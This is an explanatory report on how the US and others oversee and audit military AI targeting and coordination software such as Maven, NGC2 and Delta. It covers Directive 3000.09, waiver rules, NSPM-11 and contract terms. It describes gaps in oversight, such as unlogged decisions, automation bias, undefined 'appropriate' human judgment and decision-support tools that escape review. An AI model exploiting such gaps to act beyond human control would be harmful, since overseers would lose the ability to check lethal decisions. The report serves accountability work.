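# Oversight and auditing of military AI command and coordination systems

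## What coordination software does and who checks it

Coordination software combines information from many sources and proposes or issues tasks to several units, weapons or drones at once. Armed forces use it to put radar tracks, drone video and patrol reports on one map, pick out possible targets, suggest which weapon should hit them and send the order to whoever fires. Soldiers usually call these products command-and-control or battle management systems. They cover most of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, told a conference in September 2026 that one such system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

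Oversight means setting rules for this software, monitoring whether people follow them, and correcting or halting what goes wrong. Commanders, lawyers, engineers and legislators all do some of it. An audit is a narrower check in which someone who did not build or run the system gathers evidence and reports whether a fixed standard (a law, a contract, a test plan) was met. Most of the public evidence about oversight and audits comes from the United States.

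### The drone and the layer above it

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, distinguishes two levels of software that a drone strike can involve. Software on the drone itself may steer, navigate without satellite signals, and recognise or follow a target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. At the level above, coordination software merges the sensor feeds, keeps aircraft out of each other's way, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where, possibly for thousands of machines.

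Either layer can fail on its own. A drone that works perfectly will still destroy the wrong truck if the upper layer assigns it that target, and no test of the drone alone would find that fault. The drone can also hit the wrong vehicle after a correct order if its own tracker jumps to another one.

US policy distinguishes systems by the human's role. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. A decision support system advises a commander, for example by ranking targets, but does not release weapons itself. In public demonstrations of American coordination software, a person still orders the strike. In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande expect that to change soon, and want Directive 3000.09, the US policy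 on autonomy in weapon systems, to cover the software as well as the munition.

### Four systems in use

Maven Smart System, supplied by the data analytics company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main targeting platform and has more than 100,000 users. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a programme of record by the end of September, according to the trade news site DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). A programme of record is a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget.

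Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's replacement for the separate systems it used for artillery, supply and airspace. It has four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (computers), data, and applications. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the Army was delivering the software to I Corps, which commands troops in the Indo-Pacific.

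Lattice is a product that Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, sells to join sensors and weapons into one network. Other systems also contain it, including NGC2, where it forms part of the shared data layer, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The defence publisher Janes reports company plans to use Lattice for sensor fusion and automated fire control against drones.

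Volunteers began Ukraine's system, Delta, in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. A later order extended it to all of the defence forces, as the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. In November 2026 Germany signed a letter of intent to use and develop Delta without access to Ukraine's combat data, according to the ministry's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026).

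### One mission, step by step

Suppose a rocket launcher has fired on a brigade from farmland beside a village and driven off. The brigade has a radar, two reconnaissance drones, a patrol on the ground and four armed drones, all of which send data to the same coordination software or take orders from it. The mission and its numbers are fictional, but each step has a counterpart in a real system.

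The software first fuses the feeds. The radar gives a launch point, a drone films a truck under some trees, and the patrol reported a launcher at a farm forty minutes ago. The software matches the three by place and time and draws one symbol on the map. It may have merged two different vehicles or treated an old report as a fresh one, and the symbol would look the same either way. A reviewer would ask for the raw inputs with their time stamps, the rule for merging them, and a list of the feeds that were down at that moment. This is a lot of material. The Maven installation at US Central Command had 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Connections also drop out. During the Army's NGC2 exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026, some soldiers temporarily lost parts of the platform, and others, still learning their new tablets, kept whiteboard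 maps as a backup, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

The software then proposes a target. An image-recognition model labels the truck "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.9. Even with that score, far fewer than nine in ten such alerts may be right when launchers are rare. Suppose the drones film 1,000 trucks in a day and five of them are launchers. A model that catches 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary trucks will produce four or five true alerts and about 20 false ones, so roughly four in five alerts will be wrong. A reviewer therefore wants to know how often the model misses launchers and how often it flags ordinary trucks, both measured in similar terrain and traffic, and which version of the model was running.

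Early evidence of what this software does can be very narrow. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing, Major General Patrick Ellis explained that his 4th Infantry Division had spent a week training models to recognise wrecked vehicles on its firing range as tanks. A drone sent back video, the model flagged a wreck, a person looked at it, and the detection led to an artillery mission. There was one target, and the division roughly knew where it was. Ellis had no figure for how much time the model saved. The trial was meant to show that these steps could work together, and it did, but it could not show how often the model would be wrong on a road with civilian traffic.

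The software then ranks the four armed drones by flying time, distance and fuel, much as Maven does in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, and puts number three first. This ranking can leave out what matters most, such as the size of the warhead when the village is 200 metres away, or a helicopter about to cross the drone's path. Two headquarters may also each send a drone to the same truck. For this step, the reviewer wants to see the factors in the ranking and their weights, the list of protected sites that was loaded, and the options the officer never saw.

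A captain now has to approve the strike. The screen shows a still from the video, the word "launcher", the score and the recommended drone, and the captain approves after eight seconds. A human has made the decision, as the rules require, but people who see many correct recommendations in a row tend to stop checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. The captain would also have had to click to see how old the patrol's report was. A reviewer would want the screen as the captain saw it, the time spent on it, proof that the captain had authority for such a strike, and the share of proposals that this headquarters turns down. A share near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its proposals. The human part can become very small. In trials of Palantir's platform, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone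 or tablet, according to Rozouvan's *Special Report* for Janes.

After approval, the drone's own software matters more than the coordination software. If jamming cuts the drone's link, its onboard tracker has to stay on the right truck for the last kilometre. The coordination software may have no record of whether it did, so the reviewer also needs the drone's data.

Finally, someone has to judge the result of the strike. For example, a reconnaissance drone films smoke, and the software marks the launcher as destroyed and closes the task. But the launcher may have been a decoy, or there may have been people under nearby trees. Since the assessment relies on the same kind of video used to identify the target, a reviewer would look for evidence from another source and for a way to reopen the entry when a later report contradicts it. Errors at this stage can also affect later recommendations.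 Joe Welch, the Army's lead for NGC2, told reporters at the 2025 briefing that soldiers' reactions to recommendations are "a form of reinforcement training" for the models. If so, mistakenly approving a recommendation can train the models to repeat the error.

Delta's hit counts are harder to interpret because Ukraine rewards drone units for confirmed hits. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* puts the monthly total under this scheme at 105,798 in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. Units may have hit more targets, logged them more fully, or responded to the reward for logging them. The totals alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so an auditor would have to review a sample of the videos.

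### Classification and need-to-know

Much of what a reviewer would ask for in that mission is likely to be classified. The United States has three classification levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which rank information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. A special access programme adds further limits, so its managers can turn away even an auditor with a Top Secret clearance. Access is harder to arrange than usual for coordination software, because it draws on feeds at different levels and a full check may require access to all of them.

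The software has to enforce the same limits on its own users. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote in an internal memo that any authorised user could reach all applications and data regardless of clearance or operational need. The prototype also kept no log of what users did. An audit log is a time-stamped record of what a system received, what it recommended and what its users did. Without one, nobody could reconstruct the captain's eight seconds. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carried the Reuters story, reported that Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, that Palantir denied anyone had found vulnerabilities in its platform, and that Chiulli's superior described the memo as part of the process of finding and fixing faults. The superior's account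 of how prototypes develop is reasonable. But Anduril was publicising the prototype's speed in live-fire artillery trials that same month, and the owners of a fast system may still be unable to tell who is reading which data.

### The checking bodies

Seven kinds of organization share the work of checking this software. The table shows the American arrangement. DOT&E is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that oversees testing with ordinary users under realistic combat conditions. The department cut the office back in 2025. GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

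| Body | When it acts | Whom it reports to | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | From the first contract to retirement | Its superiors in the buying chain | Yes, by refusing a release or holding back payment, though its main job is delivery |
| Military lawyers | Before a new weapon enters use, then as advisers during operations | Senior lawyers of their service or department; in operations, the commander too | A negative legal weapons review should stop a weapon; advice on a strike leaves the decision with the commander |
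| Test offices | During development, before full fielding and after major changes | Service leaders; DOT&E reports to the defence secretary and Congress | Mostly criticise; a missing or bad report can delay a purchase |
| Senior policy officials | Before development and again before fielding, for certain autonomous weapons | The defence secretary and deputy secretary | Yes, where the rules require a senior review |
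| Inspectors general | At any time, on their own plan or after a complaint | The head of the department and Congress | No, they criticise and recommend |
| National auditors (GAO) | Mostly when Congress asks or a law requires it | Congress | No, they criticise and recommend |
| Legislative committees | In the yearly budget and defence bills, and in hearings | Their chamber, and in the end the voters | Yes, if the full legislature agrees to withhold money or change the law |

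Most of the power to stop a system therefore lies inside the department that wants it. The table leaves out one official there who has this power, the authorising official, who judges whether a system's cyber risk is acceptable and permits or refuses its use on a military network. Chiulli had this role for the NGC2 prototype. For Maven, Feinberg's memo moved the role from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, to the Pentagon's research and engineering branch. The memo also let that branch adjust the timetable if any part of the transition would hurt delivery to users, so one office now weighs both the risk and the schedule.

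It also matters whether a check is required by statute or only by the department's own policy. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster fielding. The strategy sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements unless Congress has written them into law.

According to CSIS, GAO reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its wider effort to link the services' command systems and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. This criticism alone did not stop the department from expanding Maven and starting to field NGC2 over the next eighteen months.

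Even the programme office can be hard for outsiders to identify. Feinberg promised that programme-of-record status would "create clear lines of accountability". But Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which houses the programme, had become the Super Intelligence Office, and its website named only two officials. Responsibility for Maven has moved several times since 2017 and may move again, while a separate Autonomous Warfare Command for drones is taking shape. Congress and inspectors general can presumably get the director's name by asking, but outsiders cannot.

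### Why a missile is easier to check

A missile's design changes slowly, and the rounds in a batch are nearly identical, so engineers can fire a sample and learn a good deal about the rest.

Coordination software can change from one week to the next. At the 4th Infantry Division's trials in November 2025, developers worked on soldiers' comments overnight. The division was on the eighth engineering release of its artillery application and expected the ninth by the end of the month. Welch said the Army could admit a new product to its approved network in days, a process that once took up to nearly a year. The models in the software also change, since the January 2026 strategy calls for deploying the newest ones within 30 days of their public release. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says continual changes are essential to Maven's usefulness but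 need a structured process. These changes make auditing harder because a test report describes one version, and soldiers may be using another by the time anyone reads it.

A component can also be removed for reasons unrelated to testing. Maven's language-model functions ran on Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, until the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed in 2026 over limits on Claude's military use. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic went to court. Any test of Maven with Claude would need to be repeated with the replacement.

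NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, and in October 2026 the Army hired nine firms to build more. It plans to keep adding and dropping vendors, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). A false target on the captain's screen might come from the radar maker's software, the recognition model, the data layer or the map, and no single company is responsible for all of them. Welch told Axios that the Army puts every application through code scans and risk assessments before admitting it, and during testing the monitoring tools automatically quarantined one that was behaving oddly. This is an improvement on the 2025 prototype, which hosted outside applications that had never had an Army security assessment. But a code scan looks for security holes, so an application can pass it and still rank targets badly.

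The hardest part of reviewing this software is that its effect depends on what it is connected to. Even NGC2 differs between units. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that III Armored Corps began in September 2026 with only the transport and infrastructure layers, while I Corps was to get all four. Palantir's platform varies even more. In one headquarters it may be a map that analysts read. A Palantir representative told Rozouvan that in another arrangement it sends a message over Link 16, a NATO data link, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. A review of the platform with no aircraft connected would miss its role in firing the missile.

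## Deciding which review rules apply

A reviewer first has to work out which rules cover the system. For coordination software, the answer can change when a unit connects it to another weapon or switches on a new mode. In the United States, most of the answer is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. President Trump ordered a new version in June 2026, due in early September, but no new version was public by early December. Reviewers outside the department therefore still work from the 2023 text.

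The directive is departmental policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It deals only with weapons, whereas Britain's JSP 936 covers AI across defence.

### Where the directive draws its lines

Which review rules apply depends mainly on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself once activated, while a semi-autonomous one leaves the choice to an operator.

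The glossary narrows these definitions. An operator must be a person, so software cannot be one. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of target. An officer who orders a drone to destroy any T-72 tank in a valley has therefore not selected a target under the directive, and the drone is autonomous because it picks out the tank.

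A weapon system that an officer can watch and stop is still autonomous. The directive calls it an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" if the operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer the munition, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

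The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion is the important one for coordination software. The directive relies on the department's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system", and it has no passage on software that directs several weapons at once.

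Autonomous weapons normally need a senior review, meaning approval by top defence officials. Four kinds of weapon do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, and select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment, again selecting only objects
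- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other rules on testing, user interfaces and legal review. Department guidance is also supposed to make programme offices record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. An auditor should ask for that record early, because a weapon wrongly classified as exempt skips the senior review without anyone having to request a waiver.

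### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it never defines "appropriate". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as requiring broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. On this reading, an officer could assess an area, decide to launch a weapon there and then leave it to operate alone. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly defence law, cites Sayler's reading.

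There is a fair case for leaving "appropriate" undefined. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles gives its crew seconds to decide, while a drone circling a valley may give them an hour, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But an auditor cannot measure "appropriate" without a definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision still left key terms ambiguous.

An auditor can check the more concrete requirements around the phrase. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and give clear feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. The relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources. Testers can check these requirements with ordinary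 users. A system could still pass every test and leave a captain eight seconds to approve a strike, because the directive sets no minimum time for the decision and doesn't list the facts that the captain must see.

### What the senior reviewers must verify

Three officials approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. For approval before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group from the legal, testing, AI and policy offices and the Joint Staff supports them.

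Formal development begins at a set milestone, after early design work. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use. Calling a system a prototype therefore does not exempt it from the second review once a unit uses it in operations. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
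| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The design keeps to the intended time, area and other limits, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
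| Failures | The design addresses and minimises them | Safety and cyber protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and operators can understand the interface and switch functions on and off |
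| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Only the first review lists the risk to bystanders as a separate item, and at that stage the weapon may be little more than a design. In the second review, officials can consider that risk only under the testing item, which refers to the consequences of unintended engagements. An auditor reading the approval papers should check whether anyone compared the measured error rates with the first review's assumptions about bystanders.

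An approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive gives no threshold. Someone has to compare each release with what the officials approved, which is a lot of work for software that changes every week. Many small changes could also add up to a different weapon without any one of them looking substantial.

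Little is public about how often these reviews happen. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that the directive had not yet required a senior review of any weapon. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or the department had waived the review for those that did. The Congressional Research Service says that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, though the country is not known to have any. Neither statement shows how many systems came close to requiring a review, or how their programme offices classified them.

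### Waivers and the duty to tell Congress

In cases of urgent military need, any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate rules on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that anyone followed them.

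Since December 2025 the department has had to tell Congress about each waiver. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the provision. Within 30 days of issuing a waiver, the defence secretary must send the congressional defence committees a written notice that gives the reason, describes the weapon or technology, and states how long the waiver is expected to last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The duty also applies to any successor to Directive 3000.09, so renaming the policy would not end it. But if a successor dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

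The notice can arrive a month after the waiver, when a unit may already have used the weapon. Basumallik and colleagues also criticize the lack of any requirement for the department to tell Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. They propose a follow-up notice in such cases and regular updates on waivers with no end date. An earlier law requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers. However, they warn that a waiver from a previous year might not appear in these reports.

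Section 1061 also requires no notice when an office decides that a weapon is exempt. Congress could therefore receive no waiver notices in a year when programme offices made many debatable decisions about exemptions.

### The same software in three settings

Suppose the brigade with the four armed drones uses its coordination software in three different ways.

In the first case, the software ranks twelve vehicles by how likely each is to be a rocket launcher. The captain picks one, and a pilot flies a drone into it. This needs no senior review, and the programme office can reach that conclusion in two ways. It can treat the software as part of a weapon system that includes the drone. That system is semi-autonomous, because the software only points out targets and the captain selects one. The office must still test the software under realistic conditions and give the captain an understandable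 screen. Alternatively, the office can decide that the software is not a weapon system. The directive then does not apply, so it requires neither the testing nor the understandable screen, and there may be no record of an exemption for an auditor to read.

Now suppose the captain marks three trucks, and the software decides which drone attacks which truck and sends the orders. An operator has selected every target, so this is semi-autonomous too, however much the software decides about routes and timing. It needs no senior review, but small changes could alter that:

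- The captain marks the whole field and orders the destruction of every launcher in it. That names a class of target, and the software does the selecting.
- One of the marked trucks drives away, and the software redirects the drone to a fourth truck that nobody chose.
- The product also has an autonomous mode. A weapon with both modes needs a senior review even if this brigade never uses the second one, unless the autonomous mode falls under one of the other exemptions.

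A demonstration would normally show only the mode in use, so a reviewer needs the full list of settings, including any that soldiers cannot see. The design documents and the contract are also evidence, because the exemption depends on how the department intends the system to work.

In the third setting, the captain draws a box around the farmland and sets a two-hour limit, and the software finds launchers, chooses among them and sends drones to strike. The software and drones together form an autonomous weapon system, which senior officials must approve before formal development and again before fielding. Adding a stop button would not remove this requirement, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence. If the same software guarded the brigade's base against a sudden drone attack, with an operator able to interrupt it, it would not need senior review.

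The two offices might still argue over which of them has to request the review. The drone's office could say that its drone strikes only the targets it receives, and the software's office could say that it does not build weapons. Neither argument should succeed, since no person selected the truck. But the directive requires each service to submit its autonomous weapon systems and has no rule for a function divided between two products. If a service asks, the working group can advise on whether a system needs a review.

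A headquarters may not move from the second setting to the third on its own. Under the directive, combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. An auditor could check this in the software's log of setting changes, if it keeps one.

### The gap for decision support

The same model for recognising launchers may be used in all three settings, with the same error rate. Senior officials must examine the system twice in the third setting but need not examine it at all in the first, although a mistaken ranking there could lead to the same farmer's death. The directive relies on the captain to catch the mistake. The captain can do so only with enough time and information, and only if the right vehicle is on the list.

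In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described heavy use of decision support systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Planners ask the software what to attack, which weapons to use and how to build the kill chains. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another's work. Clark argued that software may consider the same factors, but that it is almost impossible to see how it reached a decision.

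The law of war still governs the strike, lawyers may advise on it, and an authorising official must still accept the software's cyber risk. Congress has also started to create a review that applies whether or not a system is a weapon. Under section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, the department has until June 2027 to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The department must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

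A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven has 100,000 users, so it should qualify, but a specialised targeting tool in one headquarters might not. Basumallik and colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have very few users. They also note that Congress set no performance thresholds, so the department will decide what counts as a good result.

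### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets AI policy for the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It has four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the first two, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers, obtain the most advanced models quickly and adapt commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers. Under assurance, AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test it rigorously, and suppliers must not be able to disable or change it without government approval. Under accountability, agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

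Much of the rest sets deadlines. The defence secretary had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must review it every year after that. Officials also had 90 days to issue a classified annex and a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and to plan computing facilities and an AI test range. They had 120 days to revise their buying procedures, submit standard methods for testing AI, write a joint strategy on AI risk and set up a training curriculum.

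The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's October 2024 policy on AI in national security, and its associated guidance. That policy had combined wider use of AI with protections for human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the policy's risk framework largely left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, so rescinding it changed little for the third setting above. The rescission probably matters more for decision support and other software outside the directive, which the replacement policy will have to cover.

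The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed, a definition auditors are likely to meet again. It doesn't specify who does the monitoring or how quickly. A headquarters that reviewed the day's strikes each evening and then adjusted the software could arguably satisfy it. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, requiring that an operator be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If a new directive adopted the memorandum's looser wording, coordination software could count as controllable even if nobody could halt a particular strike.

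Readers disagreed about how much the memorandum changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, saw more continuity than change and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update. Horowitz is right about the memorandum's wording on testing and control, which is not a sharp break. But the practical effect on reviews depends on the new directive. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month, concerned that a rapid update could compress testing or curtail human judgment. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but too short to do a sweeping overhaul properly, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid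 repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

Three months after the deadline, it is still unclear whether the department is late with the update or has issued it without publishing it. The memorandum ordered the department to issue an update but did not expressly order it to publish one, and gave outsiders no right to enforce the deadline in court. Some members of Congress should know more, because a law for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. An auditor with access should ask which version is in force and whether the classified annex affects it.

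### What a new directive could change

Bondar and Mande of CSIS would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or in the software that commands one. They accept that the present definition already concerns what a system does, but argue that people still apply it to the drone or missile. They also cite in support NSPM-11, which requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. Their definition would settle the argument between the two programme offices in the third setting, but it would not help with the first, where the captain still selects the target. Elsewhere in the paper they would also include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That might cover the ranking software, but also a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

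In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published on the legal and security site Just Security, Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions without overhauling them, and sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap. Some of the confusion may come from the common phrases "in the loop", for a person who must approve each strike, and "on the loop", for one who watches and can intervene. The directive uses neither phrase and instead classes weapons as semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous. The case for keeping these categories is strong in the third setting, because they already lead to the right answer if officials read them carefully. A few added sentences could state explicitly that software that selects a weapon's targets is part of the weapon system. But clearer categories alone would not lead to a senior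 review in the first setting.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is sensible, because nobody can discipline a program, but it mainly establishes who is accountable for a bad strike. A reviewer also needs to know beforehand whether the captain can spot a bad recommendation. The official also said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". If that means a person approves each target, the directive's text does not support it, because the directive has a category for weapons that need no such approval.

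The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 contains the most direct proposal for closing the decision-support gap. It would require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. The ranking software in the first setting would clearly be covered. Clark called the proposal a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight of such systems but expected that the restrictions would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put its own detailed rules on autonomous weapons into law.

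"Materially influence" is also a broad phrase. A weather forecast can materially influence a strike, so the department would have to decide which systems need a full examination and which need only a short form. Guidelines are weaker than a senior review because the quoted wording would not require any named official to approve a targeting tool before a headquarters starts using it.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House text would also require the updated policy to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves autonomous or AI-enabled systems. This requirement fits well with the department's own position, and it would let an auditor check the principle of human responsibility against names and times. The department would have a year from the bill's enactment to update the policy.

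## Reviewing the contract

Once reviewers know which rules apply, they should read the contract next, because it largely determines what evidence anyone can obtain later. Companies build most coordination software and usually hold the model, their own test results and the list of changes between versions, and sometimes the logs. If the government did not secure rights to this material before signing, it has to ask for a favour or pay extra, and by then the supplier may have no competitor.

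The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster relief, had this problem with software that assesses damage from aerial images. Its officials had not obtained certain data rights at the start, so they could not share the results with other agencies and the states, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). For another product, FEMA officials saved time by using an existing contract but then could not require the supplier to run tests after the award. An investigator looking into the strike beside the village might likewise have no right to show the model's output to an outside expert or to have the model tested again.

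### Terms that an auditor will need

The contract should require the supplier to keep audit logs for a fixed period and deliver them in a format others can read. Otherwise the supplier may have deleted the log of the captain's session by the time anyone asks for it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes that AI contracts require a model card, which sets out a model's design, origin, performance and known biases, and a data card, which covers the source, labelling and gaps of the training and test data. Without a data card, a reviewer can't tell whether the launcher model's training or test data included farm trucks.

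The government also needs the right to test the delivered version on examples the supplier has not seen. Otherwise the only accuracy figures come from the company selling the model. Guidance from the White House budget office recommends keeping the government's test data away from the supplier and making it as similar as possible to the data in actual use. National security systems have their own rules, so a reviewer should check whether this guidance binds a given military purchase. Licences can also restrict testing. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, points out that when the department buys AI as a commercial product, it often accepts the seller's ordinary terms, which may limit use to one programme, group of users or computing environment. A test team from another service may then need legal advice before it can run the model.

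The contract should require the vendor to give advance notice of updates, describe the changes and allow time to retest. A small change in a version number may mean a completely new model. Anthropic cannot update a Claude model piecemeal like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Without notice, the programme office can't tell whether its test results still apply, or whether senior officials' approval still covers a weapon.

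Performance measures give the programme office grounds to withhold payment. Malone (2026), an assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, described a case of weak enforcement in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone*. She told Congress that the department had paid a contractor $1.7 billion for F-35 maintenance and support that did not meet the services' readiness requirements. On average, only half of the aircraft were available in fiscal year 2024. Software contracts also need the right measures. The brigade's model found 90% of launchers, but four in five of its alerts were wrong. It would still satisfy a contract that measured only the share of launchers found.

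Incident reporting requires a definition of an incident, a deadline and a named recipient. Without these in the contract, a supplier can quietly fix a fault for one headquarters while another keeps using the faulty version. The government can also lose knowledge of a fault if its staff don't record it. FEMA staff told the supplier of the damage software that its model struggled to distinguish types of dwellings, but they did not document this, and FEMA kept the supplier for another year. National policy has so far done little to fill the gap. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in an instruction. The House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence act do include provisions for reporting AI incidents within the department, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

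All these duties should also bind subcontractors. Otherwise the auditor's rights may stop at the main contractor, which may know little about the model it has built in. Courtney suggests a bill of materials for AI, a single file that lists every pre-trained model and software library in a product, with its origin, its security test results and the government's rights to it. Without such a list, the programme office may not know whose model labelled the truck a launcher. The list could also reveal licensing problems, since some publicly available models have licences that prohibit government use.

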